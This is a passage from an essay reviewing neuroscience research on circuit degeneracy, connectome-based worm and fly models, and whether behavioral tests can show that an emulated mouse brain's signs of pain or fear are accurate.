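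About 20 percent of the models produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the models with recordings from 99 lobsters on fifteen features, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts. On all fifteen, 452,516 models (2.2 percent of all the models) fell within the lobsters' range. These models included every possible combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak or absent, and it is weak in real animals too. Several of the other synapses also tended to be strong or to be weak, in line with measurements in real animals. Matching the lobsters' output therefore made some strengths more likely, but it narrowed the range of only one synapse.

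Requiring a closer match did not narrow the parameters much. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful models and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all fifteen features. They found 534, 633 and 207, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range. The models are simplified, and Prinz and colleagues note that requiring them to work under neuromodulators might rule out more of them. But Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation between real animals in many of the parameters that matter to this circuit.

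These results do not yet show that two circuits with the same output can feel different. The output was the firing of all three neurons, so the matching models differed in their components but hardly at all in their activity. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on neural activity could say that all 452,516 matching models would feel alike, if they felt anything. Degeneracy is a problem for an emulation when circuits that agree in one condition disagree in another, or when only the recorded neurons match.

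### Hot crabs

Eve Marder's laboratory has studied the first of these problems in the crab *Cancer borealis*, whose surroundings can vary between 8 and 24°C in a day. *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that the relative timing of the bursts stays remarkably constant between 7 and 23°C. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that circuits from different crabs respond alike in the normal range but crash in different ways. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (2013), Rinberg, Taylor and Marder isolated the neurons that set the rhythm's pace and warmed them to 31°C. Above 23°C some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped.

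Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, bathed fifteen of these circuits in fluids from pH 5.5 (acidic) to pH 10.4 (alkaline). The rhythm generally held up between 6.1 and 8.8. Outside that range, many circuits kept going while others faltered. Two circuits became weak or silent in the strongest acid, but in the strongest alkali one slowed and weakened while the other kept a strong rhythm. The fifteen circuits already differed somewhat at normal pH, so this is not a clean case of matching circuits responding differently. Haley and colleagues also did not measure the hidden differences in ion channels that they think are the likely cause.

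Models give clearer evidence because everything in them is known. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models that all kept a normal rhythm from 10 to 25°C. At higher temperatures, some models fell silent and others fired irregularly, and different currents were responsible. Removing a current could also expose differences. One model slowed down but kept its rhythm when it lost a potassium current at 10°C, yet fell silent when it lost the same current at 25°C. As that model warmed, its neurons had gradually come to rely on a current they had hardly needed before, and this change was not visible in the rhythm.

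Connectomes are a poor guide to differences in inner state. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made a hundred models with similar rhythms and changed their parameters by random amounts. Some models tolerated more change than others, but all of them were more easily disrupted by changes to the neurons' own ion channels than by changes to the synapses. Electron microscope images show the synapses but reveal little about the channels. The modelled circuit is tiny, and nobody knows whether the same holds for a mouse's brain.

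### From heat to fear

Fear and pain also take a brain far from its resting state, so they might expose hidden errors in an emulation as heat did in the models. One weakness of this inference from stomach rhythms to feelings is that the crabs' circuits crashed under conditions that crabs rarely or never meet. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* suggests that the limits of the circuits' robustness reflect the natural variation in which they evolved. Mice evolved with predators and injuries, so fear may affect a mouse's brain more as 20°C affects a crab's circuits than as 31°C does. At 20°C, different crabs' circuits behaved similarly despite their different parameters.

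Variation between animals supports the case for using animal distress tests on emulations. Living mice probably differ in their neural parameters, as crabs do, yet the grimace scale works on them. If mice with different parameters can show the same pained expression, perhaps an emulation with some wrong parameters can too.

A crab's neurons tolerate temperature changes because its ancestors survived warm tides and because the neurons adjust their ion channels throughout its life. An emulation has neither advantage unless its modelers supply it. Alonso and Marder first found models that worked at 10°C, then had to search separately for temperature sensitivities that would keep each one working up to 25°C. They stress that such combinations are hard to find at random. A mouse emulation selected only for matching a calm mouse would be like a model selected only at 10°C, and there would be no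 particular reason to expect its fear to be right. If the emulation also matched the mouse when it was hungry, cold, exhausted and drugged, its fear would deserve more trust, because far fewer emulations would pass all of those tests.

An animal's past can also have effects that don't show in ordinary conditions. Marder and colleagues describe crabs that had lived in warm water for three to four weeks. Their circuits responded to moderate temperatures much as other crabs' did but crashed only at higher temperatures. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012, circuits from wild-caught crabs kept their rhythm until 36 or 37°C, higher than the laboratory had seen before, and over the next two years the crash temperatures fell again. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* similarly argues that, after early trauma, brains with similar resting activity may differ in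 ways that appear only under later strain. If someone emulated a mouse that had been badly frightened as a pup, recordings of the mouse resting in its cage might not show what the experience had changed.

### Recorded neurons and the rest

The other problem concerns neurons that nobody recorded. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar study it in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* with two simulated networks, a "teacher" that stands for the real nervous system and a "student" that stands for the model. Both have the same wiring but differ in the properties of neurons and synapses that a connectome leaves uncertain. The researchers train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring is often not enough to make the student's internal dynamics match the teacher's, even when the network performs a specific task. But if the student also has to match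 recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons can end up behaving like the teacher's too.

A much simpler circuit, invented for this purpose, shows how this can happen. A pinch excites neurons A and B, and both excite a third neuron that moves the tail. The connectome shows that all the connections have a strength of 1. Each neuron's firing is its input multiplied by its own sensitivity, which the connectome doesn't show. If A and B have sensitivities *a* and *b*, the tail neuron has a sensitivity of 1, and the pinch supplies an input of 10, then

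tail neuron's firing = 10*a* + 10*b*

In the living mouse, *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, so the tail neuron fires at 40. Any emulation in which *a* and *b* add up to 4 will match that firing rate.

| | A fires at | B fires at | Tail neuron fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Emulation 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Emulation 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Emulation 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

If B belongs to the affective circuits, the three emulations might differ a great deal in how much the pinch hurts, even though the tail would move identically in all of them. Recording the tail neuron again would not tell them apart, but recording A would, because A fires at 10 in the living mouse and only Emulation 1 matches that. The researchers would then know that B fires at 30 without recording it.

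The wiring makes that last step possible. Without a connectome, the researchers could work out that B contributes 30 to the tail neuron, but not whether B fires at 30 through a connection of strength 1 or at 10 through a connection of strength 3. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise find that models with a connectome and models without one have qualitatively different sets of possible solutions. Researchers also can't always recover the wiring from the activity. *Symmetry-Induced Non-Identifiability in Neural Circuit Inference* describes a method meant to infer connections from neurons' firing. The inferred connections stayed much the same after the firing data was removed, which suggests that they came from the method's built-in assumptions.

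There are grounds for optimism about connectomes, because Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that predicting activity from wiring is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few others, as neurons in real brains do. But a 2026 preprint, *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, reports that when researchers retrained models of the fly's motion vision under nominally identical conditions, the models performed their task about equally well, but those with the lowest error were not reliably the ones whose neurons responded like a living fly's. Small changes in the error scores could change how the groups of models ranked.

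Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result is encouraging for emulating a mouse brain, where researchers can record only about 1 percent of the neurons at once, but it doesn't show that 1 percent would be enough. Their student network also differs from its teacher only in its parameters, whereas an emulation lacks whatever its modelers left out. If they left out neuromodulation, matching the recorded neurons might not make the activity of the unrecorded ones accurate.

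### Do harder tasks leave less room?

A brain has to do many difficult things with one set of neurons, and perhaps only a few ways of working can do them all. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this idea on 3,400 artificial networks. Each network learned one of four tasks, such as comparing two values across a delay or keeping track of a position from information about movement. They then measured how much networks that had learned the same task differed in their connection strengths, in how their activity unfolded over time, and in their behavior on sequences twice as long as those in training.

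As the tasks became harder, the networks became more alike in activity and behavior but less alike in connection strengths. Larger networks were more alike in all three. Both findings favor judging an emulation by what it does. A mouse's brain is very large and its tasks are hard, so emulations that could do everything a mouse does might have to share most of its brain activity, even if their synapses differed.

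When Huang and Rajan made training reshape the networks' internal representations more strongly, the networks' activity became more alike, but their behavior on the longer sequences became less alike. This result also favors the skeptics, because networks that agreed in familiar conditions could still disagree in unfamiliar ones. A painful injury would be unfamiliar to an emulation built from recordings of a calm mouse. The comparison is loose, because these networks started with random connections and learned only a task, whereas an emulation's modelers start with a connectome and fit it to recordings.

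### Differences that never show

Even if we accept that two systems that never differ in output cannot differ in feeling, the principle is hard to apply. Alonso and Marder's 36 models kept the same rhythm at every temperature from 10 to 25°C, so a tester who stopped there could have concluded that their differences would never affect the output. Some of those differences did affect it a few degrees above 25°C. To know that two emulations will never differ in output, a tester would have to test them under the conditions that cause distress, and those are the conditions in question.

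The reply also depends on what counts as output. If output means movement, the three emulations in the table have the same output at every pinch strength, because their tail neurons fire at matching rates. Yet B always fires three times as much in one emulation as in another. Calling that difference irrelevant means assuming that activity in an affective circuit matters to feeling only when it changes a movement. The mice with a damaged insula make this hard to believe, because an observer who scored only their writhing would have concluded that the damage had no effect.

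If output means the firing of every neuron, the reply is much more plausible. Someone who thinks feeling depends on which neurons fire and when would consider two of Prinz and colleagues' circuits equivalent if they fire almost identically, even though their ion channels differ. Mandelbaum, who suspects that the exchange of electrical and chemical signals matters, could still disagree. But this version of the reply no longer supports judging an emulation by its output, since nobody can record every neuron in a mouse. It also applies only to the conditions in which the firing has been compared. Two emulations that fire identically at rest may feel the same at rest, but one may still be in far more pain when someone pinches its tail.

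### Which recordings would narrow it down

Researchers could estimate how much their data leave undetermined with another version of Regnault's test. They would fit twenty emulations to the same mouse from different starting points, holding back the recordings of its insula. If all twenty predicted the held-back recordings, the other data would largely determine what the insula does. If the emulations disagreed, researchers should next record where the predictions differed most. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can also help choose what to record, because it can rank neurons by how much recording them would reveal about the others.

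The neurons that are easiest to record may not be the most useful. In the invented circuit, recording either A or B was enough, and the tail neuron was no use. For distress, the recordings should include the affective circuits or neurons whose activity depends closely on them. They should also cover both calm and strong states, since the crabs' circuits differed most at the extremes.

Interfering with neurons, which helped with the toy systems, may also help to tell apart models of real brains. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* compares two classes of model that fit recordings from the prefrontal cortex equally well. In one, context changes the inputs to the circuit, and in the other it changes how the circuit responds to them. Simulations suggested that a brief push to the neurons' activity at the start of a trial could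 tell the two apart. Biological detail may also help. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, some realistic constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved a model's predictions of what would happen when researchers interfered with neurons in living mice.

Because mapping the wiring destroys the brain, researchers cannot use a mouse's own wiring to choose which of its neurons to record. Researchers can recognize many of the same neurons in different flies, so one fly's connectome can guide recordings in another. Neurons don't match as closely between mice, so researchers would have to choose them by brain region and cell type.

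The researchers also couldn't make up for missing recordings by testing other mice. Bernard points out that a drug that blocks one type of ion channel may disrupt the rhythm in one animal and do nothing in another whose neurons rely on different channels. If an emulation responded to simulated morphine differently from the average mouse, it might be wrong, or it might be a faithful copy of an unusual mouse. To tell which, the researchers would need to have given that mouse morphine and recorded its response before cutting up its brain.

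## What worm and fly models show about judging by behavior

Researchers can't yet give morphine to an emulated mouse, but they can check how much behavior proves in models of worms and flies, which are simpler and already crawl, walk and feed in simulated bodies. In 2026 one group got a simulated fly to walk convincingly with a worm's nervous system in place of its own.

### Simulated worms

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, which made it an obvious animal to model. OpenWorm, an international collaboration, set out to explain how the worm's behavior arises from its physiology. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's simulation engine, built from exchangeable modules that include models of neurons and a simulation of the worm's soft tissue. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that the project had joined a model of the body, which moves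 through simulated fluid or gel, to software for building networks of worm neurons. The project's members describe the result as a platform for trying out hypotheses, for example by deleting synaptic connections to see what changes, so there is no single finished worm that could pass or fail a test.

Some tests of particular models use a loose definition of behavior. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes a model with all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses. To test it, the researchers stimulate its touch-sensitive neurons and check the neurons known to take part in a behavior such as crawling forward. If most of those are strongly active, they count the worm as crawling, even if it doesn't move.

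In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) modeled how neural activity produces muscle forces and how those forces produce movement. Their simulated worm crawled forward, crawled backward and turned, but only when they stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons. They were looking for combinations that produced coherent movement, so the movement was partly a result of their selection.

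BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, has a brain of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), which reprints part of the team's paper, describes how they built it. The team collected data on the neurons' shapes, ion channels, electrical properties and connections, then built the neurons one by one and joined them. At that point the model was accurate only in structure, and the team had to optimize it further before its network behaved realistically. When connected to a simulated body, it zigzagged toward an attractive target as living worms do.

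The zigzag proves little by itself, because a simple program that turned whenever a smell weakened might zigzag too.

### A map of how signals spread

Researchers can also check a worm model without watching it move. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to a flash of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

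They then compared the measurements with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did respond more on average, but the overall agreement was poor. *R*², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, which means the simulation did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. Choosing the best-fitting strength and sign for every connection, without adding new ones, improved the fit, but it was still poor.

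Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release these chemicals properly. The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm.

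The atlas is an imperfect standard. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free. The same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, so even a faithful emulation should not match every entry. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. Even so, many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on the simulation.

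The atlas is valuable for validating a worm emulation because it involves neither behavior nor signs of distress. A modeler can stimulate each simulated neuron in turn and compare the resulting map with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for a core group of neurons that control crawling. Nobody has anything as complete for a fly, let alone a mouse.

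### Predicting what a fly's neurons do

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain, all in the same simple way. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and it leaks back toward rest when the input stops. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Modelers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The input that one neuron gives another each time it fires is

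number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts × (+1 or −1)

The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and software guesses each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's release sites seem to use GABA or glutamate, the model treats the neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. The strength of each synapse, 0.275 millivolts, is the only number that Shiu and colleagues tuned. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, at about 80 percent of its maximum. Because the voltage leaks, roughly 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

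Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions against living flies, often by using light to switch on the same neurons, and 91 percent were correct. The largest experiment covered 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87 percent. On the predictions outside this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84 percent.

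Two other results are more convincing. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to salt. The model predicted that activating them would discourage feeding, and it did in living flies. Shiu and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring.

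The model also has clear weaknesses. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect, and the model made wrong predictions for some circuits that work by inhibition. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, which it sometimes is, the discouraging effect of bitter tastes disappeared. When they made every synapse 30 percent stronger, 95 percent of the predictions stayed the same. This makes the model robust, but it also makes the predictions a poor test of whether the synapses are 30 percent too strong.

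Lappalainen and colleagues modeled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's visual system, leaving 734 properties of the neurons and synapses to be set by training. They trained 50 versions to detect motion in video, without using recordings from living flies, and compared the results with 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten best versions correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer is known.

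Versions of the model that detected motion better tended to have more realistic neurons (a correlation of 0.60). But while two groups of versions had neurons that preferred opposite directions, the same neurons in a third group had no preferred direction at all, and that group's average error was only about 1 percent higher than the best group's. A recording of one cell type, T4c, distinguished the groups much better than their error did. Keeping only the versions in which T4c preferred the correct direction was enough to get two of its input types right as well.

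### The embodied fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, whose team included Shiu, released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, relays the company's claim that this was a "real copy" and not an agent based on reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop with four parts:

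1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu and colleagues' brain model calculates its response.
3. Software translates the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviors.

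Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A living fly has over a thousand. Eon uses two types for turning (DNa01 and DNa02), one for walking speed (oDN1) and one for grooming, along with MN9 for feeding. The brain model can signal a left turn, but it does not move the legs directly. They follow controllers that researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The team also chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing should affect variables such as turning speed, and acknowledges that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary.

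Eon lists many limits. The neurons are simplified, the fly has few senses and few behaviors, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The model of the visual system runs, but its activity is "decorative" and hardly affects what the fly does. The company says its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behavior. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published code for the brain model but not for joining it to the body, which was the new part.

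The Carboncopies Foundation objects that a preprogrammed body can make almost any signal look like behavior, because a body already programmed to balance and walk will smooth a noisy or badly timed signal into a step. In the foundation's diagram, a random number generator or another animal's brain replaces the fly's, and the output still looks like a fly. The foundation adds that the virtual world may be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The neurons that light up in the video could also mislead viewers, because they belong to a separate visual model, not the one that triggers the behavior.

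This criticism is right about the walking but too harsh about the feeding. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled control shows that the step from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's actual wiring, so the brain model is partly responsible when the embodied fly starts to eat. But the brain model had already shown, without a body, everything the video shows about feeding.

Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and would ask for comments. By early October 2026, it seems to have published neither the framework nor a direct reply to the Carboncopies Foundation. The task may be hard for anyone, since Linssen and Koene think an overall measure of fidelity is difficult even to define.

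### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a model fly another animal's brain. They chose a combination that could not be right to show how easily people could overinterpret models like Eon's.

The brain was a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. As in BAAIWorm, the number of synapses set the strength of each connection and the transmitter set its sign. The body was a published model of a fly, with 42 actuators in its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. Brunton and colleagues mixed the sensor signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell.

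The worm's motor neurons then fed an artificial neural network, the decoder, which compressed their activity into 16 numbers and turned those into forces at the fly's joints. Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning to copy the leg movements of real walking flies. They did not train the worm's neurons or the random connections from the body, so all the learning took place in the decoder.

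The model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons were rhythmically active, but only because the moving legs sent them rhythmic signals. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless and conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity." They say that even an accurate brain and an accurate body make a meaningless model if the connection between them is unrealistic.

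Others had built a similar combination in earnest. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* describes a robot that walks under the control of simulated worm circuits. Its builders wanted it to move well, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the worm's neurons mean anything.

In an emulated mouse, the decoder would be part of the output channel. A modeler who trained the decoder on recorded grimaces could get it to produce a pained expression from an entirely wrong brain emulation, as long as the emulation's activity differed between a pinch and no pinch.

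*eLife* published the paper with its reviews on August 17, 2026. The editors consider the evidence for the basic claim solid, but the reviewers had reservations, some of which limit what can be concluded from it. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked them to do so, or to shuffle the worm's wiring. Another pointed out that worms move by undulating, so the decoder may have relied on a rhythm that the worm's wiring produces well. A third doubted that the approach would work as well for behavior that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

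The first reviewer also wanted the warning to cover any model with many adjustable parameters, whatever its training method. *eLife* marks the paper "Not revised", and no revised version seems to have appeared by early October.

The third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues would have known that the model was useless if they had put a fly's brain in it. Anyone testing an emulation faces the same question, because they will be using a brain from the right species. A partial answer is to replace the brain with a random network, retrain the decoder and see whether the fly still walks. If it does, its walking is no evidence that the original brain was right. If it doesn't, the original brain contributed something, but that doesn't show it was right, because a worm's brain might also contribute a useful rhythm.

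### Which behavioral tests survive

If a worm's brain can produce good walking after training as easily as a fly's can, then good walking is as uninformative as the pinch was for the two observers. Shiu and colleagues' sugar test is much more informative, because the true wiring passed every time and shuffled wiring passed 1 time in 100. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the wiring is true rather than shuffled by about 100.

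| Behavioral test | Would a wrong brain pass? | What is left of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The body moves naturally after training to imitate the animal | Yes, a worm's brain did | Nothing, unless a random brain fails after the same training |
| The fly finds food, grooms and eats in a simple world | Often, if its builders supplied the routines and chose the links | Evidence about what triggers each routine, but not about the movements |
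| The neurons linked to a behavior become active | Perhaps, since nobody has to see the behavior | A check on activity, which needs recordings from living animals |
| The right stimulus triggers the right response | Shuffled wiring rarely does | Good evidence about that pathway |
| Switching single neurons on or off changes behavior as in the living animal | A nearly right brain often would | The best of these tests, above all when nobody knew the answer beforehand |

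The last two tests are good at rejecting a brain with scrambled connections, but a laboratory that has carefully mapped a mouse's brain is unlikely to have scrambled them. Its mistakes would be subtler, like synapses that are 30 percent too strong, and passing would barely change the odds that the model has such mistakes. Natural movement also has one remaining use. If a model fails to walk after a great deal of training, something is probably wrong, though the fault could lie in the brain, the body or the training.

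On the view that an accurate copy must come first, an emulated mouse's success in a maze is weak evidence of accuracy if anyone trained the emulation, or its body, to run mazes.

### Harmful stimuli

Nobody seems to have tested any of these models on a stimulus that would injure the living animal. For the worm, the closest test is touch. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a model with the complete connectome that crawls backward or forward when researchers stimulate the associated neurons or apply a force to its body. In flies, Shiu and colleagues used bitter tastes, which flies avoid. Eon's brain model also responds to something large rushing toward the fly, which makes living flies flee. The neurons that detect it activate descending neurons involved in escape, but the company has not given the body an escape routine, so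 the fly could keep walking toward the banana when those neurons fire. Whether or not anything in the model could feel alarm, this sign of it would be missing because the company did not connect the escape neurons to an escape movement.

Suppose Eon added the jump routine, and its simulated fly jumped when its feet touched something hot. The jump would look real because a controller had learned it from real flies, so its appearance would not be evidence about the emulated brain. If the true wiring triggered the jump and shuffled wiring did not, that might be evidence, but only of nociception.

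Even in a living fly, much of such a response may not involve the parts of the brain where one might look for feeling. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a combined map of the fly's brain and nerve cord. Most neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, and central brain regions only weakly influence these loops. The map also contains a cluster of visual, touch and hormone-related neurons that the researchers think handles threats, but they have not yet tested this.

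A pass would also provide almost no evidence about lasting fear. Shiu and colleagues' model has no internal state, hormones or learning, so little in it could stay changed once the heat was gone.

Living worms pass a more demanding proposed test, which is to weigh a reward against something harmful, but Shiu and colleagues' model already does something similar in a crude way. It predicted that strong bitter input would stop a fly from feeding even on very sweet food, while strong Ir94e input would stop it only when the food was less sweet. Living flies behaved as predicted. The model has one tuned number, and its neurons are silent at rest. Few people would say that it dislikes bitter food, so we would need better evidence than the same kind of trade-off to conclude that an emulated mouse was in distress.

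## Whether accuracy in perception and thought extends to pain and emotion

The tests that models of worms and flies have passed mostly concern sensing, moving and feeding. An emulated mouse might see, find its way and remember accurately long before anyone tested its fear or pain. Someone who thinks an emulation must be shown to be accurate before its signs of distress can be trusted would want to infer from those successes that its circuits for pain and emotion are accurate too. That inference works only if errors in different parts of a brain model tend to occur together.

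Suppose a researcher initially gives a 30 percent chance that her emulation is accurate throughout, 30 percent that it is accurate in perception and thought but wrong in its affective circuits, and 40 percent that it is wrong throughout. Suppose also that an emulation can learn mazes normally only if its perception and thought are accurate. If hers does so, she can rule out the last possibility, and her confidence in the affective circuits rises from 30 to 50 percent. A hundred more mazes would leave it at 50, because she would expect the same results under either remaining possibility. How much the mazes tell her about pain therefore depends on how likely she initially thought it was that only the affective circuits were wrong.

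### Reasons to expect accuracy to carry over

A mouse's visual cortex and its amygdala, a region central to fear, consist of similar components. Researchers would image and trace both with the same microscope and software, and turn synapses into connection strengths by the same rules. If a rule were badly wrong, the emulation's vision would probably suffer along with its fear, so accurate vision is some evidence that the rule is right. Similarly, Shiu and colleagues tuned the one adjustable number in their fly model on feeding, and the model also predicted grooming well.

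Mazes also test emotion to some extent. A mouse searches a maze because it is hungry, and keeps to the walls because open spaces frighten it. An emulation that did both would need something that functions like hunger and fear, unless its modelers had added a reward signal by hand.

Models of the mouse's visual cortex provide the best evidence that accuracy can carry over to new cases. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that were watching videos. They then froze the main part of the network and fitted the rest to new mice. With under 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model reached an accuracy of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the best that noisy recordings allow. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than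 an hour of recordings to do as well in every mouse. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and drifting stripes better than the single-mouse models did, although it had learned only from natural videos.

The network is a simulation, not an emulation, and it suggests one way in which vision may be unusually easy to model. Its only information about a mouse's internal state was running speed and pupil size, and removing that information lowered accuracy by just 2.8 percent. Fear and pain are largely changes in internal state, so a model's success at predicting visual neurons with almost no information about that state is weak evidence that it would get fear or pain right.

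### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuropeptides are small molecules that drift between neurons without crossing a synapse and act on any cell with a matching receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where this could happen in the worm. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which have each receptor, and which peptides activate which receptors in laboratory tests. They counted two neurons as connected if a peptide from the first could plausibly reach a receptor on the second.

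When Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that peptides travel only short distances, peptides made 34 percent of all possible connections between neurons, and when they assumed that peptides travel throughout a region of the body, the figure rose to 44 percent. Synapses make 2.5 percent, and only about 5 percent of the pairs that short-range peptides connect also have a synapse between them. In the wiring diagram, the neurons of the worm's feeding organ are almost cut off from the rest of its nervous system, but peptides connect the two in both directions. The map is a draft of possible connections, most of which nobody has measured in action.

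Peptides act more slowly than synapses and help control feeding, sleep and arousal in many animals. Substance P, which drug companies tried to block to relieve pain, and the brain's own opioids are both neuropeptides. Monoamines such as serotonin and dopamine also act mainly outside the wiring diagram. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) reports that a few hub neurons in the worm broadcast monoamines to many others, so a mistake in modeling one hub could affect much of the network.

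Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that most neurons in the mouse's cortex seem to make several neuropeptides, so a model that omits them should have some trouble with perception as well as emotion. Randi and colleagues add that peptides may not spread as effectively through a mammal's larger brain. The model should have more trouble with emotion, mainly because emotions last longer. A neuron's response to a moving dot is over in a fraction of a second, and fast signals across synapses can account for most of it. A fright can last for minutes and hunger for hours, which gives slow chemical signals more time to take effect.

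Emotion also depends more on the rest of the body than perception and thought do. *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* describes how signals from the internal organs reach the amygdala through the brainstem and thalamus. According to *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress*, neurons in one part of the amygdala detect carbon dioxide themselves, and another part is sensitive to steroid hormones. To reproduce emotion, an emulated mouse would therefore need a simulated bloodstream as well as simulated muscles, even though it could run mazes well without the bloodstream.

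### Where researchers have recorded

Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes record most easily near the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues cite recordings of about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Electrodes can reach deeper structures, such as the amygdala and the brainstem, but they record only several thousand neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides on a large scale is harder still.

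The most detailed models follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice, less than 0.2 percent of the number in one mouse's brain. Researchers call such models digital twins when they use them in place of the recorded neurons in further experiments. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) goes below the cortex, but it models signals arriving from the eye. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses digital twins of the visual cortex, and lists its reliance on them, without direct experiments, as its most important limitation.

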